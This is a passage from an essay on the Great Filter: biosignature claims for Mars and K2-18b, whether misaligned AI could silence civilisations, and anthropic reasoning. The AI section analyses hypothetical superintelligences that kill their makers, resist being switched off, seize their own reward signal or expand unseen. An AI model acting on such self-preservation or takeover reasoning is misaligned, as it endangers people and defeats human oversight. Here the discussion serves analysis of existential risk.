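Bostrom's argument requires that life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. Impacts have blasted rocks off Mars that later landed on Earth, and microbes might have made such a journey in either direction. If Martian life shared an ancestor with us, it would not be a second example of life beginning. Biologists could test for shared ancestry by checking whether living or well-preserved Martian organisms use the same genetic code and basic molecules as life on Earth.

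Complex life on Mars would be bad news even if it shared an ancestor with life on Earth. If the two lineages separated as simple cells and both later became complex, then complexity evolved twice, and that step is unlikely to be the filter.

If life can spread between stars, a single improbable origin could seed thousands of planets, and the improbability of life beginning would then no longer explain why there are so few civilisations. M depends on how many planets have life, however they got it. An exchange of life between Mars and Earth would add at most a few inhabited planets for each origin, so it would have little effect on M.

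### What surveys of exoplanets could show

Astronomers may find life on a planet orbiting another star before they settle whether Mars has or had life. They look for biosignatures, such as gases that organisms produce, in the light that passes through or reflects off a planet's atmosphere.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, calculated how much one detection should change our beliefs about the number of planets in the Galaxy with detectable biosignatures. They treated every order of magnitude from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁸ as equally likely for this number, and assumed that the Galaxy has ten billion potentially habitable planets, about 3,500 of them within 100 light years of us. If a complete search within 100 light years found exactly one planet with biosignatures, the probability that the Galaxy has over 100,000 such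 planets would be more than 95 per cent. Finding none would make little difference, because it would rule out only numbers well above a million.

Their result assumes that the biosignature is genuine and that life does not spread between stars. It also covers only the emergence of life. If three million planets in the Galaxy have biospheres and no civilisation has become visible, the combined probability of the steps from simple life to a visible civilisation must still be below about one in a million. The evolution of complex cells or intelligence could account for some or all of that improbability.

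Haqq-Misra and colleagues therefore propose looking for technology on the same planets. A suitable telescope could search for the waste heat of large structures or for artificial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons. They describe four possible outcomes and estimate how many habitable planets astronomers would have to observe to establish each one.

| Planets with life | Inhabited planets with technology | Likely place of the filter | Planets to observe |
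|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Behind us, or there is none | About 50 |
| Common | Rare | Our recent past or our future | About 100 |
| Rare | Common | Behind us, at the origin of life | About 300 |
| Rare | Rare | Probably behind us, but another could lie ahead | About 3,000 |

The last column shows why technology is hard to study where life is rare. Astronomers have to find inhabited planets before they can learn what fraction of them has technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that a search of about 60 planets that found no signs of life or technology would put an upper limit of 64 per cent on the fraction of inhabited planets with technology. But they get this figure by assuming that 5 per cent of the planets, three of the 60, have life that the telescope missed. If none of them has life, the search can't show how often life leads to technology.

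Haqq-Misra and colleagues would be most worried if life turned out to be common and technology rare. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) expect this pattern if a late filter lies close to our stage, because technology like ours is faint from a distance and would not last long. But an improbable step just before our stage would produce the same pattern. If intelligence almost never evolves, astronomers will see many planets with life but no technology, even though no civilisations were destroyed there.

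The types of atmosphere on other planets could narrow this down a little, as Mills and colleagues suggested. If oxygen-rich planets are common, fewer of the hurdles behind us could explain the silence, though intelligence still could. Ruins would be more direct evidence, because they would show that a species had reached our stage and then failed.

Even under the hopeful outcome in the first row, something could still be preventing expansion. If astronomers found many planets with long-lasting technology but no sign that any of their inhabitants had settled other stars, the reason would probably be a barrier to interstellar travel or a lack of interest in it, since these civilisations would have survived. In the terms used earlier, s would be high and v low.

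### The claim from Mars

In September 2025 NASA announced a possible biosignature in a mudstone that its Perseverance rover had drilled in Jezero crater, the site of an ancient lake. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots with minerals of iron, phosphorus and sulphur. On Earth, microbes can produce such minerals when they use organic matter for energy, but the minerals can also form without life. The sample is still on Mars, and laboratories on Earth would probably have to examine it to determine whether microbes made them.

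If scientists confirmed that microbes made the spots, it would be the mildest version of Bostrom's bad news. The life would be simple and billions of years old, and scientists could not tell from the minerals alone whether it shared an ancestor with life on Earth. A confirmed biosignature could therefore leave open whether that life arose independently, which is the question that matters most for the Great Filter.

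### The claim from K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet about 2.6 times as wide as Earth and 8.6 times as massive, orbiting a small red star 124 light years away. In 2023 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge reported methane and carbon dioxide in its atmosphere, along with a hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes almost entirely from marine life. The team thinks K2-18b may be a "hycean" world, with an ocean beneath a hydrogen atmosphere.

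In 2025 the team used another instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope and reported stronger but still tentative evidence for DMS, or for a related gas called dimethyl disulfide. The data were about 20 times as likely under a model that included these gases as under one without them. That is not enough to establish an improbable claim. Someone who had put the probability of DMS at one in 1,000 beforehand should raise it only to about 2 per cent.

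The choice of alternatives was also a problem. In a reanalysis described in Universe Today's *How the Evidence for Alien Life on K2-18 b Evaporated*, Luis Welbanks and colleagues tried more than 90 other models, most of them containing some hydrocarbon. Almost all fitted the data at least as well as DMS, and propyne, a simple hydrocarbon, fitted better. A model that fits better than the one alternative tested may still be one of many that fit. Another independent reanalysis, *The Atmospheric Composition of Sub-Neptune K2-18 b and Implications for its Formation* (2025), found that the DMS signal disappeared in its most comprehensive models.

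The team has not withdrawn its interpretation. *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to ten planets and searched for more than 150 trace gases on each. It found hints of complex molecules on K2-18b and two similar temperate planets, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, but not on the other seven. The team argues that an instrument fault should have affected all ten, so the signals probably come from the atmospheres, but says astronomers need more observations to identify the molecules and to tell whether life or ordinary chemistry produces them.

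The claim now is that something on K2-18b probably absorbs infrared light, but nobody has shown that it is DMS. Similar hints on two other planets don't particularly favour life, because planets of the same kind could share the same non-biological chemistry. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) examines whether DMS could form on K2-18b without life. The ocean is also in doubt. *Organosulfur Chemistry on sub-Neptunes* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether such a planet could have formed with enough water.

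Confirmed life on K2-18b would probably tell us more about the origin of life than confirmed life on Mars would. Microbes could travel between neighbouring planets much more easily than across 124 light years, so life on K2-18b would be far more likely to have an independent origin. It would also have begun on a world very unlike ours, which would suggest life doesn't need conditions like those on early Earth.

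Finding signs of life on a planet like K2-18b would tell us much less about planets like the Earth. Kopparapu (2026), in *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common*, points out that astronomers tend to find the most detectable example of anything first, not the most typical. K2-18b is large and has a light, puffy atmosphere, so a gas in the atmosphere of a planet like it gives a signal about 32 times as strong as it would on a planet like the Earth circling a similar star. The Webb telescope could therefore detect the gas 32 times as far away, in a volume of space about 30,000 times as large. Inhabited planets like K2-18b could be 30,000 times rarer than inhabited Earths and still be equally likely to provide the first detection.

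An ocean under hydrogen may also prevent technology from developing, since Mills and colleagues found that even an open fire needs nearly as much oxygen as the Earth has today. Life there would make an improbable origin of life a much worse explanation for the silence, but complex cells, oxygen-rich air and intelligence could still be hurdles behind us, and M could still be small.

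## Could advanced AI be what silences civilisations?

Advanced AI seems to fit Bostrom's description of a plausible late filter, a technology that virtually all civilisations discover and that almost always leads to disaster. Any species that builds computers could go on to build machines more intelligent than itself, and rivalry might push most species to do so before they knew how to control the machines. But unlike nuclear war or engineered germs, AI may outlast the civilisation it destroys, so anyone who blames it for the silence has to explain why we don't see the machines.

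### The case for AI

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has made the best-known case that advanced AI could silence civilisations. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they naturally develop AI and later superintelligence (AI that far surpasses its makers).

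Garrett sees danger both before and after a technological singularity. Before it, rival groups will probably weaponise AI. Machines decide so quickly that a conflict could escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. After the singularity, a superintelligence might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses energy and space, and kill them, for example with an engineered virus. He doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, because a superintelligence would gain little from biological parts that are slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

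Garrett thinks a civilisation on several planets would be safer, because if disaster struck one, the others could learn from it. But he thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. Software can improve almost without physical limits, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and the harsh environment of space. He therefore expects nearly every civilisation to face the dangers of superintelligence before it has settled a second planet.

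He therefore puts the typical lifetime of a communicating civilisation at 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he suggested it might be less than 100 years, roughly the time between 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, and 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive.

Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the astronomical factors to be about 0.1 a year when multiplied together, and adopts an optimistic value of 0.1 for the combined factors of life, intelligence and technology:

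$$N_{\text{Drake}} \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, the Galaxy would contain one or two at any time, which is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find any.

Only this last multiplication is derived. The lifetime is a guess about the future of human technology, which Garrett extends to every other species. It agrees with the searches, but so do many other guesses, so the agreement is only weak support. Garrett says that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, so the searches could easily have missed more than two civilisations. He also notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below his optimistic 0.1. If the right value were one in a million, a new civilisation would appear every ten million years, and an average of one would exist at a time even if each lasted ten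 million years.

Garrett's figures require a much stronger filter than his conclusion suggests. At one new civilisation a century, the Galaxy would have produced 100 million in ten billion years. If one in 1,000 escaped the danger and lasted a million years, the average lifetime would be about 1,150 years, and the equation would still give only about 12 civilisations now. But 100,000 civilisations would have survived over the Galaxy's history, each with a million years to start settling it. If survivors are visible, AI must have stopped all but a few in 100 million, and the slow progress of spaceflight is far too little evidence for that.

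In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) proposes AI as the cause mainly by ruling out other threats. He argues that natural disasters are too rare, that climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond to, and that nuclear weapons are hard to make and have not destroyed us so far. AI spreads more easily, and its makers don't fully understand it. He compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and cites the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans spread into their territory.

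Bailey also uses two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not share its makers' values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. Together, the two theses suggest that conflict between a civilisation and its machines could be common.

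But Bailey rejects an early filter largely because it would make the Earth unusual, so he assumes that many civilisations have reached our stage. He admits that there is no astrobiological evidence for AI as the filter, and says that finding an alien AI without its makers would support the idea, but nobody has found one. An AI driven to acquire resources would also have a reason to leave home, and Bailey imagines AIs travelling through space and wiping out any biological rivals that reveal themselves. If such machines were common and billions of years old, it is hard to see why they would have left the Solar System alone.

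### Would the AI be visible?

Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilisations as a further sign that something stops every civilisation within a few centuries. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) replies that the window of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilisations but not to the machines that replace them, and that our searches should detect those machines' activities too. One reader of that article asks what would happen over billions of years if just one such machine outlived its makers.

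The suggestion that spreading to other planets offers protection makes this problem worse. If a hostile superintelligence could travel between planets, several planets would be little safer than one, and the machine would already be spacefaring. If it could not, we would need to explain why a machine capable of exterminating its makers can't make a journey that they were close to making themselves.

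The objection is older than Garrett's paper. Gregory Lewis (2012), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, found it in a blog post by Hanson, who wrote that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Katja Grace had already examined the idea in more depth, using the self-indication assumption. Lewis reasoned that an AI spreading from star to star is an example of the lasting expansion that the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. If misaligned AI had destroyed many civilisations, we should see the AIs, or they should have destroyed us too.

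Lewis concluded that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead of us, the less they should think that misaligned AI is the main danger, and vice versa, although the two beliefs often go together. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Sandberg on self-replicating probes, reached a similar conclusion in 2014. He argued that an advanced AI could easily colonise the universe once built, so the filter must come before anyone builds one. If AI is easy enough that we may be about to build it, the filter is probably behind us.

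People worried about AI have not necessarily based their concern on the silence. Under another copy of Lewis's post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a commenter reported that people at the Singularity Institute, an organisation devoted to the danger from AI, had always thought that misaligned AI makes the silence harder to explain. Another pointed out that if the filter is late and AI is not the cause, some other danger in our future must be much more likely than misaligned AI.

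### Adding the AI to the calculation

The chance that a civilisation survives and is visible is s × v, as before. But a civilisation can also perish, with chance 1 − s, and leave behind a visible AI, with chance u. Since the same civilisation can't do both, the chances add up:

$$q = s\,v + (1-s)\,u$$

The earlier limits on survival left out the second term. To see how much it matters, suppose that v is 0.9 and u is 0.5. Then

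$$q = 0.9s + 0.5(1-s) = 0.5 + 0.4s$$

Even if nobody survives, q is 0.5, and if everybody survives, it is 0.9. By the same 95 per cent limit as before, M × q can be at most about 3, so M can be at most 6 if nobody survives and 3.3 if everybody does. The silence would therefore show that civilisations are rare, but we could infer almost nothing about s from it. If M were 1, for example, the chance of an empty sky would be 61 per cent if nobody survived and 41 per cent if everybody did, so the silence would be only slight evidence that civilisations don't survive. If M were 0.001, the two chances would be almost equal.

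The formula can also be written as

$$q = u + s(v-u)$$

So a low chance of survival makes an empty sky more likely only if v is larger than u. The table shows four cases in which M is 10,000.

| Visible survivors (v) | Visible AIs (u) | Chance of an empty sky if nobody survives | Chance of an empty sky if everybody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100% | Almost 0% |
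| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 37% | 37% |
| 0 | 0.5 | Almost 0% | 100% |

The pessimist's case depends on something like the second row, in which survivors are usually visible and the misaligned AIs of dead civilisations almost never are. If the two are equally visible, as in the third row, the silence is no evidence about survival. If the misaligned AIs are more visible, the silence is a hopeful sign.

If M is 10,000 and almost no civilisations survive, u can be at most about 0.03 per cent. If M is 100 million, as Garrett's figures imply, u can be at most about three in 100 million. Almost all misaligned AIs would therefore have to die, stay at home or keep quiet.

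The silence can also help us compare possible causes of a late filter. The astronomer in the earlier example thought that M was either 0.001 or 10,000 and gave near-universal failure a prior probability of 1 per cent. Suppose she splits that 1 per cent equally between AIs that take over, half of which are visible, and causes such as germs, which leave only one civilisation in a million visible.

| What happens to civilisations | Before the silence | After, if her prior for rarity was 30% | After, if it was 0.1% |
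|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys nearly all of them, and half the AIs are visible | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Something else destroys nearly all of them | 0.5% | 1.6% | 83% |

In the last column, she has become confident that nearly all civilisations perish and also more confident that AI takeover is not what kills them. Both changes come from the same observation, as Lewis's argument implies. Anyone who blames AI therefore needs a reason for u to be close to zero that applies to almost every civilisation.

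### A war before superintelligence

A war that kills everyone and wrecks the machines would leave no AI for us to detect. Garrett's example is a nuclear war that starts because armed forces have handed decisions to fast, competing AI systems. These systems only have to make a war more likely or harder to stop. They aren't superintelligent and don't need goals of their own.

This is a sound way to lower u, but it changes the argument. The civilisation dies before its technological singularity, so its fate is not evidence of how often civilisations survive one. AI would also only contribute to a danger that existed without it.

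The war would also have to be almost universal. Suppose that at least half of the civilisations that avoid it go on to become visible, either as survivors or as misaligned AIs. If M is 10,000, no more than six civilisations can have avoided the war, so it must have wiped out 99.94 per cent of them. For most, this would have had to happen quickly. If there are 50 years between the first AI weapons and superintelligence, each civilisation would have to face a 14 per cent chance of being wiped out in every one of those years. If AI develops very quickly, as Garrett claims, the annual risk would have to be even higher, because there would be fewer years in which the war could happen.

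The destruction would also have to be permanent because, as Bostrom pointed out, a species has time to collapse and recover. The descendants of a war's survivors could build AI again, and they might know what went wrong the first time.

### An AI that dies with its makers

An AI might also destroy its makers deliberately and then fail. Early machines would depend on people to run power stations, repair equipment and make computer chips, so a machine that released a deadly virus too early would soon lose its electricity. A reader commenting on Walton's *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* imagines AIs that copy their makers' skills well enough to destroy them but still make errors in unfamiliar situations, until one of those errors destroys the AI too.

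Advanced AI could silence civilisations, but only if its abilities fell within a narrow range. It would have to be able to kill a whole species, including members in remote places, yet be unable to keep its own hardware running afterwards. An AI that could plan the killing would probably recognise that it still needed its makers, and it could wait until robots had replaced them. A careless AI, or one that people used to make a weapon, might not wait, but it is hard to believe that nearly every species would build one of those before a more careful one.

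Craig Walton, an Earth scientist, thinks a singularity that destroys both a civilisation and its machines is a more reasonable filter than machines that kill their makers and then stay put, but he doesn't describe a mechanism. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests that physics might be "booby trapped", so that an experiment every advanced civilisation eventually tries unforeseeably wrecks the planet. The great advantage of this explanation is that a single cause would work everywhere. A superintelligence might run the experiment sooner than its makers would have, and it would be destroyed along with them.

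An explanation of this kind also requires the machine to be destroyed before it has sent out even one lasting probe. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calculates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in two seconds. Nobody knows whether so small a probe could build anything when it arrived. But if larger ones can, a machine has a strong reason to send some early, since copies elsewhere protect it against this kind of accident. It could also carry out its most dangerous experiments far from home. If 10,000 civilisations each built such a machine and the trap destroyed 99.9 per cent of them before they spread, ten would still spread.

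### An AI that stays at home

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that the machines may survive but have no wish to expand. They expect organic intelligence to last perhaps only a few thousand years before machines take over and last for billions of years. Natural selection favoured survival and competition in our ancestors, but machines will not have evolved that way. They therefore "need not be aggressive or expansionist", and may lead quiet, contemplative lives.

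This shows that a machine could stay at home, but nearly all of them would have to do so to explain the silence. Rees and Livio don't claim that they would, and they recommend searching for Dyson spheres and for alien artefacts in the Solar System. They suggest that machines may prefer to live in deep space, where weightlessness would make it easier to build massive structures. Such structures would make the machines easier to detect.

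Walton replies that machines can evolve too. Evolution by natural selection needs only variation, inheritance and a process that favours some variants over others, and machines that copy themselves would have all three. Perfect copying might prevent evolution on one planet, but not across the Galaxy. Signals between distant copies would take thousands of years, and each copy would have to adapt to local materials and sources of energy. The copies would gradually diverge, and the ones that spread fastest would become the most common.

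This argument explains why machines that had started to spread would find it hard to stop, but it doesn't show that every machine would start spreading. Walton recognises this limit when he says that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay at home completely.

Walton's other argument is more directly about AI as a filter. He finds it contrived that a machine would be aggressive enough to destroy its makers but have no interest in anything beyond its own planet. This combination is possible, though. A machine with a small task might kill people only because they could switch it off, or destroy them by accident while using up the materials it needed. Or it might gain control of the signal its makers used to reward it and act only to keep that signal on, a failure known as wireheading. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives wireheading as an example of a goal that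 needn't involve rapid expansion.

Even machines like these would have reasons to look beyond their own planet. A machine that killed its makers because they were a threat should also guard against asteroids and rival machines from other stars. If it wants its reward to continue for as long as possible, its own sun will eventually threaten that. Backups and probes to watch for danger would take few resources compared with the value of what they protected. Some machines might care only about the next few minutes and take no precautions, but they would also have had little reason to plan the destruction of their makers.

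If the orthogonality thesis is right and intelligence can go with any goal, the machines of thousands of different species should have many different goals, which makes it harder to believe that they would all want to stay at home. A surviving civilisation might contain a faction that leaves against the wishes of the rest, whereas a single machine in control of a planet might have only one goal and so no such faction. This is a fair reason to think that u is lower than v. But for u to be as low as 0.03 per cent when M is 10,000, almost every machine would have to prefer staying at home, despite the differences between the species that built them.

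*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a related proposal that Sergey Popov made in May 2026. He suggested that civilisations may delegate their most important decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. If civilisations want to settle the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI would have no reason to do so.

Popov's proposal mostly concerns living civilisations with machines to advise them. It gives a reason for v to be low, so it could explain the silence without extinction. If AI stops both living civilisations and misaligned machines from expanding, the silence is equally consistent with every civilisation surviving and with every one dying out.

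Sergey Ivliev, who wrote that description, answers Popov that what is rational depends on one's goals. A rational AI might refuse to build an empire and still want backups. In Ivliev's calculation, a programme of probes is worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of surviving it, exceeds the cost of the programme. That cost could be tiny for an advanced civilisation. There are about 10,000 stars within 100 light years of a typical starting point, so a civilisation launching one probe a year would need about 10,000 years to send one to each. Ivliev's argument doesn't require every civilisation to find this worthwhile, because a small minority would be enough to spread machines across a large region.

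### An AI that spreads unseen

Ivliev himself thinks machines probably would expand, but quietly. They would send small probes that spend most of their time dormant, use little power, communicate rarely and copy themselves only within strict limits. He calculates that if each arriving probe produced two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion within a few million years. None would need to enclose a star or give off enough heat for us to notice from a distance, so the infrared searches for large-scale engineering would miss them.

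If a misaligned AI expanded like this, u would be low even though the machines were everywhere. But most of the reasons for keeping quiet would apply equally to a civilisation that survived. Ivliev expects caution because uncontrolled copying is dangerous, large projects are wasteful, and visitors may want to avoid disturbing living worlds. An AI that had exterminated its makers seems less likely than a surviving civilisation to care about living worlds. Quiet expansion therefore lowers v at least as much as u, and if v is no higher than u, the silence does not support doom.

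Ivliev thinks that even quiet machines should have left something in the Solar System. The Moon, asteroids and certain stable orbits could preserve a small artefact for a very long time, and he takes the lack of any clear find as a sign that no old wave of expansion has reached us. He prefers the explanation that no civilisation within reach of the Solar System ever developed a self-sustaining machine industry in space. He roughly estimates that humanity might be 50 to 200 years from that threshold, and suspects that it is hard to reach partly because AI is hard to control. But he accepts that the absence of such civilisations could also mean that intelligent life is rare.

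The absence of artefacts is weak evidence so far. Ivliev describes the search for them as underdeveloped, and an inactive object the size of a suitcase on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice. But quietness would have to be common and also last for billions of years. Walton's argument about evolution casts doubt on whether it would last, because a billion probes that copy themselves, even rarely, give a faster-growing and less cautious variant many chances to appear. Ivliev relies on checks that limit copying and can shut a probe down, but these would have to work across distances that messages take years or centuries to cross.

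A machine might instead remain unseen because it moves too fast. If an AI sent out probes at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, they would cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide only about 100 years behind the light from their departure, so their victims would have little warning. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that a young civilisation should therefore expect an empty sky however common such machines are, because it can exist only where they have not yet arrived.

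But a fast-moving AI would go unseen only until it arrived. Any AI in the Milky Way that set out at that speed more than about 100,000 years ago would be here already. If 10,000 civilisations reached our stage at random times over ten billion years, we would expect only 0.1 of them, on average, to have reached it in the last 100,000 years. Another commenter adds that if fast-moving machines were common, they would have filled the Galaxy long ago, and nearly all young civilisations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. Our late arrival would then be surprising, unless civilisations are rare.

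### Is an empty sky reassuring about AI?

If misaligned AIs should be visible and we see none, perhaps they rarely arise. Shmi makes a similar argument in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, starting from the Copernican principle, the assumption that humanity is not special. If AI could seize the Earth and keep growing, the same should have happened in countless other places, and some stars should have suddenly dimmed, brightened or disappeared. Nobody has seen this. Shmi concludes that, unless we are unique, something usually halts growth before it becomes visible from other stars.

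Shmi estimates that humanity's energy use has already grown by a factor of about ten million, and would have to grow by a further factor of between 1,000 and ten trillion to be noticeable at astronomical distances. Shmi therefore expects this growth to run into some unknown kind of trouble within roughly the next five to seven tenfold increases. The trouble might even be self-destruction, but Shmi rules out the unlimited growth of an indifferent machine. Shmi sees "a lot of good reasons to worry about the Great Filter" but none to worry about the usual story of AI takeover.

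One commenter objects that we also see no civilisations that survived AI. If the lack of visible misaligned AIs shows that AI rarely destroys civilisations, the lack of visible survivors should equally show that civilisations rarely survive AI. The commenter uses the same reasoning to argue that AI is the chief destroyer of civilisations, since no living ones have reached us, and says that both arguments are unsound. The natural conclusion from both absences is that hardly any civilisations have reached our stage.

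Shmi's argument, like the pessimist's, works only if M is large, and it also requires a special reason for the absence of survivors. Under the formula, if M is 10,000 and half of misaligned AIs are visible, no more than about 0.06 per cent of civilisations can have perished in a way that leaves an AI able to spread. That limit would be very reassuring, and it would hold even if something else had killed most of the others. But if nearly all civilisations survived, v would have to be below about 0.03 per cent, so thousands of survivors would all have to be hidden while misaligned AIs were conspicuous. If M is much less than one, the sky will almost certainly be empty however dangerous AI is.

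A limit on growth wouldn't necessarily protect us either. If no machine could ever use more than 1,000 times as much energy as humanity does now, every AI might stay invisible from other stars, but an AI could still kill everybody on Earth using far less energy than we already produce. Another commenter on Shmi's post makes the same point and would prefer humans to be safe and in control when they reach any such limit. Shmi replies that an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity and then stop before it became visible. That may be right if machines can keep growing, but the proposed explanation for the silence is that something limits their growth.

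Lewis gives an example in which AI is extremely dangerous but is not the Great Filter. Suppose that intelligent life has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of arising on a given planet, and that a civilisation then has only a one in ten chance of getting safely through its technological singularity. The observable universe would almost certainly contain no other civilisation, so there would be no survivors or misaligned AIs to observe.

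The sky would look the same if the chance of disaster were 1 per cent. To tell these possibilities apart, people would have to study how AI systems behave and how well their makers can control them. Walton allows that the risk from an AI that expands may be very high even if we are the first to build one. Humanity could then be the first civilisation that AI destroys, and perhaps the only one, if that AI settled the Galaxy before any other civilisation appeared.

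## Does the fact that we are here to ask change the answer?

If alien settlers had taken over the Earth a billion years ago, humans would almost certainly not have evolved to notice them. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions we need to exist limit what we can observe. It applies to Hart's Fact A because anyone who asks why aliens never settled their home planet must have evolved on one that aliens left alone.

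The silence is still evidence, because the selection effect applies only to expansion that would have stopped us from arising. It doesn't explain why we detect no signals or scattered Dyson spheres. The number of observers also matters. If no civilisation ever expanded, there would be about 1,000 times as many people at our stage as there would be if expanding civilisations had taken over 99.9 per cent of the galaxies before anyone else could evolve there. Everyone at our stage would see an unsettled galaxy in either case.

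Even rare expanding civilisations could produce the second kind of universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* models self-spreading machines that make every galaxy they reach unable to produce observers. If these machines began to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, they would occupy half the universe by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had launched them. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Philosophers disagree about how to treat our own existence as evidence, and therefore about whether we should favour universes with more people in our position.

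### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gets more weight the more observers in our position it implies. Under its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, or from some group of them called the reference class, so the weight depends on the share of those observers who are in our position rather than on their number.

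Mark Xu's post *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, illustrates SIA with an example from Bostrom and the philosopher John Leslie. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

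| Probability of tails | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before you see the room number | 50% | 99% |
| After you see that it is 10 or lower | 1% | 50% |

Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, but a low room number would be surprising if there were 1,000 rooms, so you should strongly suspect heads. The doomsday argument has the same form. According to this argument, being among the first hundred billion or so humans would be surprising if there were going to be trillions, so humanity will probably end early. Under SIA, this conclusion doesn't follow, because existing at all is evidence for a larger population, and this exactly cancels the evidence from being early.

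### Grace's argument for a late filter

SIA may block the doomsday argument, but Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, found that combining SIA with the Great Filter leads to another doomsday argument. Her argument, which Hanson described in his blog post *Very Bad News*, compares three possible worlds with three planets each. In one world the filter comes before life, in another before intelligence, and in the last before space colonisation. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the two early-filter worlds, but all three do in the late-filter world. If the three worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA gives the late filter a probability of three in five.

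The shift is much larger with realistic numbers of planets. To apply SIA to the astronomer's earlier example, we multiply each row by M, the expected number of civilisations at our stage.

| M | q | Prior × chance of an empty sky | Multiplied by M | Probability under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 0.29685 | 0.000297 | 0.0004% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00300 | 0.000003 | Almost 0% |
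| 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00693 | 69.3 | 99.9996% |

SIA weights the row with many civilisations ten million times more heavily than the other rows that the silence leaves. This raises the probability of near-universal failure from about 3 per cent to above 99.999 per cent. Even if the astronomer had started by giving such failure only one chance in a million, she would end at about 96 per cent.

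Hanson had supported SIA partly because it blocks the doomsday argument. After reading Grace, he wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk. In *sia and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace addressed why SIA doesn't cancel her version too. A longer future for humanity adds people later on but nobody at our stage, so SIA doesn't make that future more or less likely. But easier early steps would put people at our stage on more planets, so SIA favours them, and the silence then requires the later steps to be harder. A critic tried to refute her in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* but later withdrew the objection.

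Grace also thinks we can become more pessimistic without first choosing between the rules. In her honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), she compared SIA, SSA and a third rule that usually agrees with SIA. She says in her summary, *anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that all three tend to favour larger filters ahead. But SSA does so only if the reference class includes people who have survived the coming dangers. It then makes those dangers seem larger because fewer survivors would mean that our stage made up a greater share of the class.

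### What SIA would be certain of

The near-certainty in the table applies to q, not directly to extinction. SIA favours a large M, but it doesn't distinguish civilisations that die from those that survive unseen, since both leave the same number of people at our stage.

A pessimist who accepts SIA therefore no longer needs independent evidence that civilisations are common, but still has to show that survivors would be visible. The earlier example, in which a barrier might hide every survivor, already assumed that M was large. Near-universal doom was still unlikely in that example, even with 80 per cent confidence that survivors were visible.

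As one commenter on Grace's summary observes, SIA also makes AI a smaller concern relative to other existential risks, presumably because a misaligned AI could itself be visible.

### Is SIA a good rule?

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher, a thought experiment that Xu also describes. In it, physicists have two equally good theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right. Most people think that nobody can settle a question in physics this way, yet the last table's answer to a question about how life evolves depends on the same reasoning.

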